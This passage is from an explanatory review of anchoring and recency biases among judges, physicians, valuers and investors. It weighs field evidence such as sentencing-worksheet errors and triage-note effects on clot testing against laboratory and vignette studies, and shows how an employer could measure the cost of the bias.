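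Researchers can control for the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, but their measures are cruder than what the lawyers and the judge saw. Whatever the measures miss affects both the lawyers' demands and the sentence, creating a link that looks like anchoring. Lawyers also adapt to judges. A prosecutor who knows that a judge is severe may ask for more, and the judge's severity will then look like the prosecutor's influence. Imhoff and Nickolaus mention German court data in which both sides' demands predicted the sentence, and note that the seriousness of the crime could explain the link.

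Paperwork errors offer a way round this. Courts in Maryland use worksheets to calculate a recommended sentence, which judges are free to ignore. Bushway, Owens and Piehl's *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2011) used the fact that about one recommendation in ten contained a calculation error. If two offenders should have had the same recommendation but one worksheet shows a higher figure by mistake, the merits of the cases cannot explain why the second offender gets a longer sentence.

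The wrong figures influenced sentences, mainly for crimes that are less common and more complicated to sentence. For property crimes, Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendations themselves had any effect, perhaps because judges see so many of these cases that they don't need the worksheet. Tentative evidence suggests that parole boards later undid some of the remaining influence. This is the best evidence that a number can change a real sentence, but it is weaker evidence of bias, because a judge who doesn't know that a worksheet is wrong has good reason to trust it. Errors may also be more likely in complicated cases, so the comparison still depends on matching similar cases.

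In 2011, Shari Diamond and colleagues analysed videotapes of real jury deliberations. They concluded that the danger from lawyers' requests had been overstated, because real jurors seemed to react less favourably to the plaintiff's figure than participants in experiments did.

### A word in the triage note

Medical researchers use "anchoring" to mean more than the pull of a number. A physician anchors by settling on an early piece of information, often a diagnosis, and adjusting too little to what comes later. An anchoring index cannot measure this, because there is no numerical distance between one diagnosis and another.

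Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. The patients all had diagnosed heart failure and came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill if doctors miss it. Before the physician sees a patient, a nurse writes down the reason for the visit. In 4.1 per cent of visits the nurse had mentioned heart failure, for example by writing "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB".

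The researchers compared visits to the same physician, and adjusted for the patients' age, medical history, pulse, oxygen level and other recorded differences.

| Outcome | Heart failure not in the note | Heart failure in the note | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 13.4% | 8.8% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes until the test, if tested | 74.9 | 90.4 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
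| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 71.1% | 78.0% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot found in the emergency department | 0.23% | 0.08% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Clot found within 30 days | 1.1% | 1.2% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

The last row matters most. It shows that about as many clots turned up over the following month in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure as in the others. If nurses had mentioned heart failure in patients who were less likely to have a clot, physicians would have been right to test them less, and fewer clots should have turned up. Ly and colleagues conclude that the note delayed the diagnosis without providing useful information about the risk.

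Seth Walsh-Blackmore, who summarised the study for the emergency medicine site JournalFeed, objects that nurses are unlikely to have mentioned heart failure at random. When nurses did not mention it, patients were more likely to have a fast pulse (21.2 per cent against 13.7), recent cancer (16.0 against 12.8) and a previous clot (12.6 against 11.1), all of which make a new clot more likely. When nurses did mention it, patients were more likely to have been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year (43.6 per cent against 25.5). Some of the tests counted as a search for a clot also have other uses.

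Ly and colleagues accept that the notes were not random. They reply that the differences between patients did not translate into different rates of clots, before or after adjustment, and that the results were similar in a smaller sample of closely matched visits. They also consider that the patients, rather than the notes, may have influenced the physicians. Someone who tells the nurse that their heart failure is getting worse will probably tell the physician the same. The early information would then have come from the patient, but it would still have been a poor guide to the risk of a clot.

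The reply is fairly strong, because testing fell by about a third, while the confidence interval excludes a fall in clots of more than about a fifth. But it has two weaknesses. Physicians order a test when a patient's risk passes some threshold, so two groups with the same average risk can warrant different rates of testing if one has more patients near the threshold. Physicians can also see signs that the database does not record, such as swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure. The finding of a delay also rests on few patients. Among the 4,392 visits with the mention, physicians found about two clots in the emergency department, compared with about ten expected at the rate for other visits.

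Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and expect anchoring to explain only a small part of late diagnoses.

### After a memorable patient

Physicians also react to their own recent cases. Using the same veterans' data, Dan Ly had found in 2021 that physicians tested later patients for clots more often after one of their patients had one. In the same year Manasvini Singh published a study of births in which doctors tended to switch between vaginal and caesarean delivery after a complication with the previous patient. Such reactions are recency effects in terms of the updating rule, though medical researchers usually attribute them to availability, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind.

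A single patient should change an experienced physician's beliefs very little. Suppose a physician has seen 1,000 breathless patients, 11 of whom had clots, and the next one also has a clot. The rate in the physician's experience rises from 1.10 to 1.20 per cent, which justifies hardly any extra testing unless the physician has learned from the new case to recognise a sign they used to overlook.

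Physicians who had just seen a clot looked for another one, which is assimilation, while doctors in the delivery room avoided repeating a choice that had gone badly. Both reacted to how the last case turned out, whereas the asylum judges reacted to their own last decision, becoming less likely to grant a claim after granting one.

In the closest experiment, by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues (2010), internal medicine residents read six written cases, each with a diagnosis, and rated how likely the diagnosis was to be correct. They then diagnosed eight new written cases as quickly as they could. Four of these resembled cases from the first round, and second-year residents were less accurate on them because they often gave the diagnosis they had recently seen.

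### Direction and size

In both medical records and invented cases, a recent diagnosis makes physicians more likely to suspect the same condition again, and early information narrows what they look for. The sizes of these effects are harder to compare. The residents' mistakes were wrong answers to cases with a known solution, while the records show rates of testing, and nobody knows the ideal rate. Converted with the usual formula, the drop in testing after a mention of heart failure corresponds to an effect size of about 0.26. That is well below the corrected 0.40 to 0.62 from the legal experiments, but it comes from a different profession, and the anchor was a word rather than a number. Medical vignettes don't provide a better comparison. Berthet reports that, in the three broadest studies in one review, anchoring affected between 6 and 88 per cent of physicians or cases.

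In law, both experiments and records show sentences moving towards the requested figure. Records cannot confirm the most striking experiments, which used dice, because courts don't record random numbers that a judge happens to hear. The Maryland worksheets are the closest field evidence, and they suggest a limit to anchoring, because judges there showed no sign of following the recommendation for property crimes. That category includes shoplifting, the crime in the dice experiment, where experienced German judges and prosecutors did anchor. The Germans had only a short file and could not draw on colleagues or their own court's sentencing habits, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in country, period and source of the number.

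Only one study seems to have observed the same judges making the same kind of decision both in an experiment and in court. Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni examined how American felony court judges set bail. With fictitious cases, the judges responded to relevant facts such as the defendant's criminal record. In their actual decisions, they followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. The fictitious cases alone would have understated the prosecutor's apparent influence. But prosecutors read the criminal record too, and if they base their recommendations on it, a judge who weighs the same facts will appear to be just following the recommendation.

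## When an experimental result carries over to professional work

Ebbesen and Konečni compared the same judges' bail decisions in invented and real cases. Such comparisons are rare, so most of the evidence on whether laboratory results apply at work comes from studies that each examine one difference between the two settings. A valuer at work, for example, has more practice and more at stake than a student in a laboratory, and the valuer's figures have real consequences.

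### Higher stakes

Economists often suspect that people anchor in experiments because little depends on their answers. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this by giving 1,236 university students in Nairobi several well-known tests of judgement. Each student first answered two questions of one kind with no bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about 1.30 or 130 US dollars) for a correct answer. The researchers chose the size of the bonus at random for each session. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

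The anchor was plainly arbitrary. Students whose phone number ended in a digit from 0 to 4 entered the first two digits of their year of birth, 19 or 20. The others entered 100 minus those digits, 81 or 80. Students then answered questions such as whether light takes more or fewer minutes than their number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave an estimate between 0 and 100. An estimate within 2 of the right answer could earn the bonus.

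The anchoring index, which is the rise in estimates for each extra unit in the anchor, was 0.49 with no bonus, 0.49 with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. At every level of pay, students with a high anchor therefore gave estimates about 30 points higher than those with a low anchor. The correlation between anchor and estimate was between 0.38 and 0.60, depending on the question. Raising the bonus a hundredfold might have lowered the index slightly, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.15.

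The students tried harder for the large bonus, spending 39 per cent longer on the tests overall and 121 seconds instead of 98 on each anchoring question. Enke and colleagues see this as evidence against Lieder's model, in which people adjust further from the anchor when errors have worse consequences. A defender of the model could reply that students with only vague beliefs about Jupiter would adjust only a little at each step, so another 23 seconds would hardly change their answers.

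The large bonus clearly improved performance on only one test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answers were wrong, where the share of correct answers rose from 38 to 48 per cent. People can catch that kind of mistake by checking their first answer, but thinking longer about a question on Jupiter brings no new facts. The students in Nairobi had only their memories, whereas higher stakes at work may also lead people to collect more evidence. The experiment therefore shows that motivation alone does not remove anchoring, but not what people do when motivation leads them to better information.

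Experts overestimated how much bonuses would improve performance. Enke and colleagues showed 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how participants had performed without a bonus, and asked them to predict performance with a small bonus and a large one. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25 per cent and the large one to improve it by another 25 per cent. Their predictions were especially inaccurate for anchoring.

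### Practice with the task

Professionals might resist a bias that students show. In 1991, Smith and Kida reviewed research on auditors and concluded that common biases are often smaller when experts do tasks from their own job (cited in Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon, 2008, *Novice and expert judgment in the presence of going concern uncertainty*).

In *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008) asked 300 Scandinavian finance professionals and 213 university students to estimate long-term stock returns, and varied the background information that people saw first. The students' estimates showed a very large anchoring effect. The professionals' effect was much smaller, but still large enough to matter economically.

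Knowledge alone could produce this gap. Suppose people treat the anchor as a hint and weigh it sensibly against their own belief. If s is the typical error of the belief, h is the typical error of the hint, and the two errors are unrelated, then:

weight on the anchor = s² / (s² + h²)

Suppose students and professionals are estimating yearly returns, and everyone thinks the anchor is typically wrong by 6 percentage points. A student whose own guess is also typically wrong by 6 points gives the anchor a weight of 0.5, while a professional whose guess is typically wrong by 2 points gives it a weight of 0.1. Raising the anchor from 2 to 12 per cent then raises the students' estimates by 5 points and the professionals' by 1. Even 1 point matters over time, because 100 dollars grows to 761 dollars in 30 years at 7 per cent a year but to 574 at 6 per cent.

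In this example the professional is as suggestible as the student, and both would anchor equally if asked about the length of a river. Resistance to anchoring that comes from knowledge should therefore disappear on unfamiliar questions, and a test of bankers on general knowledge is weak evidence of how they value shares.

People who choose finance may differ from students in other ways, so comparing the two groups can't show that expertise causes the difference. In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, Mayer and Rebholz (2025) addressed this by training some participants, but not others, before a perceptual estimation task. Across two preregistered experiments with 567 people in total, the trained participants anchored less. This supports a causal reading of the metastudy described earlier, in which people who felt well informed were less anchored, although training for an experiment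 provides far less experience than a career.

Familiarity with a task does not by itself protect people from these biases. Northcraft and Neale's estate agents were doing familiar work and still anchored almost as much as students, and the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones. Kahneman and Klein suggest why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, arguing that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns.

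Judges never find out what the right sentence was. Estate agents see a sale price, but it also depends on who happened to bid. Both can practise for decades without learning how far an earlier number moved them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition would therefore predict resistance to bias better than years of service. But the rule isn't strict. Asylum judges alternated less between granting and denying asylum as they gained experience, even though they rarely learn whether a decision was right.

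### Finding the people who will err

Individual anchoring scores are too unreliable for an employer to use in deciding whose work to check. Röseler and colleagues calculated 146 average correlations between people's scores on different questions, using several scoring methods, and only 33 exceeded the usual minimum of 0.3. Many of the higher ones seem to reflect something other than anchoring, such as a habit of giving large numbers. The highest, 0.93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing the same anchor.

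More questions make a test more reliable. If the average correlation between questions is r, a test of k questions has a reliability of:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Röseler and colleagues found an average correlation between questions of 0.13, which gives the typical six-question study a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.8, a common standard for judging individuals, would take about 27 questions.

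Experiments may not reliably measure how susceptible each person is to anchoring. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, designed an experiment to get reliable scores, with 17 usable questions on subjects from polar bears to lottery odds. The predicted reliability was 0.72, but three of the four scoring methods gave zero and the fourth gave 0.15. The 78 participants did anchor on 14 of the 17 questions, although the researchers had explained the bias and asked them to resist it.

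An anchoring effect can be strong on average without showing who is most prone to it. If nearly everyone moves about the same share of the way towards an anchor, the remaining differences between people mostly reflect how much they know about the topic of the question, such as polar bears or lotteries. An employer can therefore expect its valuers to anchor as a group but can't tell which of them will anchor most. Any remedy would have to apply to everyone, for example by keeping the asking price out of the file until the valuer has written down a figure.

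Forecast bias, the tendency to project recent changes too far forwards or to expect them to reverse, seems to be a more personal trait. In *Extrapolators and contrarians*, Andersen, Dimmock and colleagues (2026) measured it in a laboratory experiment with Danish investors, then looked up the same people's share trades in administrative records. In a 2024 working-paper version, they reported that participants extrapolated on average, but a large minority were contrarians, who expected reversals.

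Forecast bias in the experiment predicted what kind of shares people bought, but it was a poor predictor of when they traded. Extrapolators bought shares with higher recent returns than contrarians did. The difference was about 3 percentage points of past one-year return for each standard deviation of forecast bias, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of the paper. Extrapolators were also less likely to sell shares on which they had made large gains, and they moved more money into shares after the market had risen.

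Participants who bought recent winners also tended to sell shares at a loss. The same pattern appeared among 316,770 Danish investors who had not necessarily taken part, so the volunteers were probably not unusual in this respect.

The link is real but modest, because the 3 points are small compared with the tens of points by which individual shares' yearly returns differ. The score therefore describes a tendency and can't predict a person's next purchase. An abstract of an earlier version, which Toulouse School of Economics (2023) posted for a seminar, gave the difference as 5.7 points, so the estimate also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. The same abstract reports that forecast bias was not associated with higher performance, which counts against the idea that extrapolators are spotting real trends.

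Forecast bias may be easier to measure than anchoring because some people expect a rise to continue and others expect it to reverse, whereas an anchor pulls nearly everyone the same way. In Sarnoff's card experiments, recency was also concentrated in a minority who showed it repeatedly. The forecasting task also resembles what investors do when they trade. These explanations are guesses, but a study of both biases in the same investors could test them.

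### Hypothetical and real choices

People answering a vignette may be wrong about what they would do, or unwilling to say. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared such answers with real votes. Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. A leaflet described each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and a few other characteristics, so the researchers knew what official information the voters had.

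In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens of these municipalities to judge invented applicants described by the same characteristics. Some respondents read a paragraph about one applicant at a time, as on the leaflets. Others saw two applicants together, or saw the facts in a table. The researchers then compared the effect of each characteristic on survey answers with its effect on the real votes. They also had students and staff at a university in Zurich take one version, in which respondents had to choose between two applicants.

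| Survey design | Average gap from effects in real votes | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice, university sample | 7 points | 28 points | not possible |

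Origin had the largest effect in the real votes, where applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The two-applicant table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single-paragraph design was most like the leaflets, but none of its estimated effects of origin were distinguishable from zero. The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

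Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that respondents paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Respondents who accept everybody without reading shrink every estimated effect towards zero. If a penalty of 17 points applied to all voters, but 72 per cent of respondents clicked "accept" regardless, the survey would show a penalty of about 5 points.

None of the designs predicted the overall rejection rate well. The best one implied that voters would reject 21 per cent of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37 per cent. A vignette can therefore show what sways people, and even by how much, while getting the frequency of the decision wrong.

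Inattention could have the opposite effect in anchoring experiments, making anchoring look stronger than it is at work. A careless respondent in the Swiss survey accepted everyone and so ignored the applicant's origin, but a careless respondent who has to give a number may settle on the one already on the page. No single correction would convert hypothetical results into real ones, because hypothetical questions overstated the effect of suggested prices on payments in the pay-what-you-want studies, while Ebbesen and Konečni's fictitious cases understated the prosecutor's apparent influence on bail.

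The Swiss voters and survey respondents came from the same population but were not the same people at the same time. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) compared the same employers' real decisions with their survey answers. They sent 3,002 invented applications for real apprenticeships in Germany and recorded which ones led to an invitation. Eight weeks later they asked the employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, telling them that these applicants were fictitious. In both parts they varied the applicant's apparent ethnic background and whether the applicant had dropped out of higher education.

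The survey results did not match the employers' behaviour well for either characteristic. Leaving out respondents who tended to give socially acceptable answers, or who made little effort, did not improve the match. But only 480 employers, or 16 per cent, completed the survey, and the person who answered it may not always have been the one who handled the application.

The two situations also differed in more than whether they were real or hypothetical. In *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, a response to a critic, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) accept that the effect of an applicant characteristic can depend on what else varies. They reply that the two situations can't be matched exactly, because an invented application sent to a real employer competes with real applicants whom researchers can't control.

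Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked Hungarian internet users how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions, then invited them to do so nine months later. Of the 769 eligible people, 62 per cent consented and 21 per cent completed the donation. The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28, so willingness explained about 8 per cent of the variation in what people did. Attitudes predicted willingness better, while demographic characteristics such as age or education predicted donation better.

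*When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* (Möller and Petzold, 2026) reviews 16 validation studies. It finds that vignettes often identify the right causes but overstate how often people act when the real choice places little burden on them or social norms are weak. When strong norms combine with a heavy burden, as in hiring discrimination or compliance with regulations, vignettes misjudge both the causes and the frequency. The Swiss votes fit this pattern if the burden matters more than norms, because discrimination by origin was a sensitive subject but a secret vote placed almost no burden on the voter.

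Surveys on discrimination test influences that people can notice and may want to hide. In an anchoring experiment, a judge who reads one file with one sentencing demand can't tell which answer would look biased, because the bias shows only in comparison with judges who saw a different demand. Social pressure should therefore distort anchoring experiments less, though the stakes still differ between experiments and professional work.

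### From a vignette to the cost of a bias

Suppose 100 valuers at a bank read the same description of a house, but half see an asking price of $280,000 and half see $320,000. Their average valuations are $291,000 and $309,000. If the valuers were assigned to the groups at random and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the asking price pulled the valuations towards it.

It also gives an anchoring index of 18,000 / 40,000, or 0.45, but only for valuations based on a short description with nothing to look up. A valuer who has walked through the house and collected recent sales may give the asking price a different weight, such as 0.10 or 0.60.

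Even the correct anchoring index for real work would not show how much anchoring harms accuracy. Suppose the valuers' own estimates are typically wrong by 12,000 dollars and asking prices by 16,000, and the two errors are unrelated. The earlier formula then puts the best weight on the asking price at 12² / (12² + 16²), or 0.36. The table compares this case with one in which the number is uninformative but lies just as far from the valuers' own estimates, typically 20,000 dollars.

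| Weight on the number | Typical error if it is an asking price | Typical error if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.10 | 10,900 | 12,200 |
| 0.36 | 9,600 | 14,000 |
| 0.45 | 9,800 | 15,000 |

Valuers who give the asking price a weight of 0.45 make errors only 200 dollars larger than the smallest possible, and 2,200 dollars smaller than if they had ignored the price. Giving the same weight to an uninformative number raises their typical error by a quarter. Valuers who gave the asking price a weight of only 0.10 would look less biased in the vignette but make larger errors at work.

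The bank could measure all this by withholding the asking price from a random half of its files until the valuer has recorded a figure. Valuations and asking prices will rise together even in that half, because both reflect the quality of the house. Suppose valuations rise by 0.60 dollars for each extra dollar in the asking price when it is hidden, and by 0.78 when it is visible. The weight that valuers give the asking price is then:

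(0.78 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.45

The bank could use later sale prices to find which mix of hidden-price valuation and asking price predicts best, whether a weight of 0.45 on the asking price is too much, and the cost or benefit in dollars. If errors follow a bell curve, about 190 files in each half would give the bank an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between typical errors of $12,000 and $9,800. Asking prices may also influence sale prices, which would weaken the test, though the analysis of 14,000 home sales suggests this influence is small.

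Courts and hospitals can seldom withhold information at random, so researchers there need a figure that varies for reasons unrelated to the case, like the errors in Maryland's sentencing worksheets. They also need a later outcome to check decisions against, like the clots that doctors found within 30 days in the triage-note study. To study how one case influences the next, they need cases in random order instead of a random figure. The asylum courts had a nearly random order but no record of which decisions were wrong. The Indian loan experiment had both, but its decisions had no consequences for borrowers.
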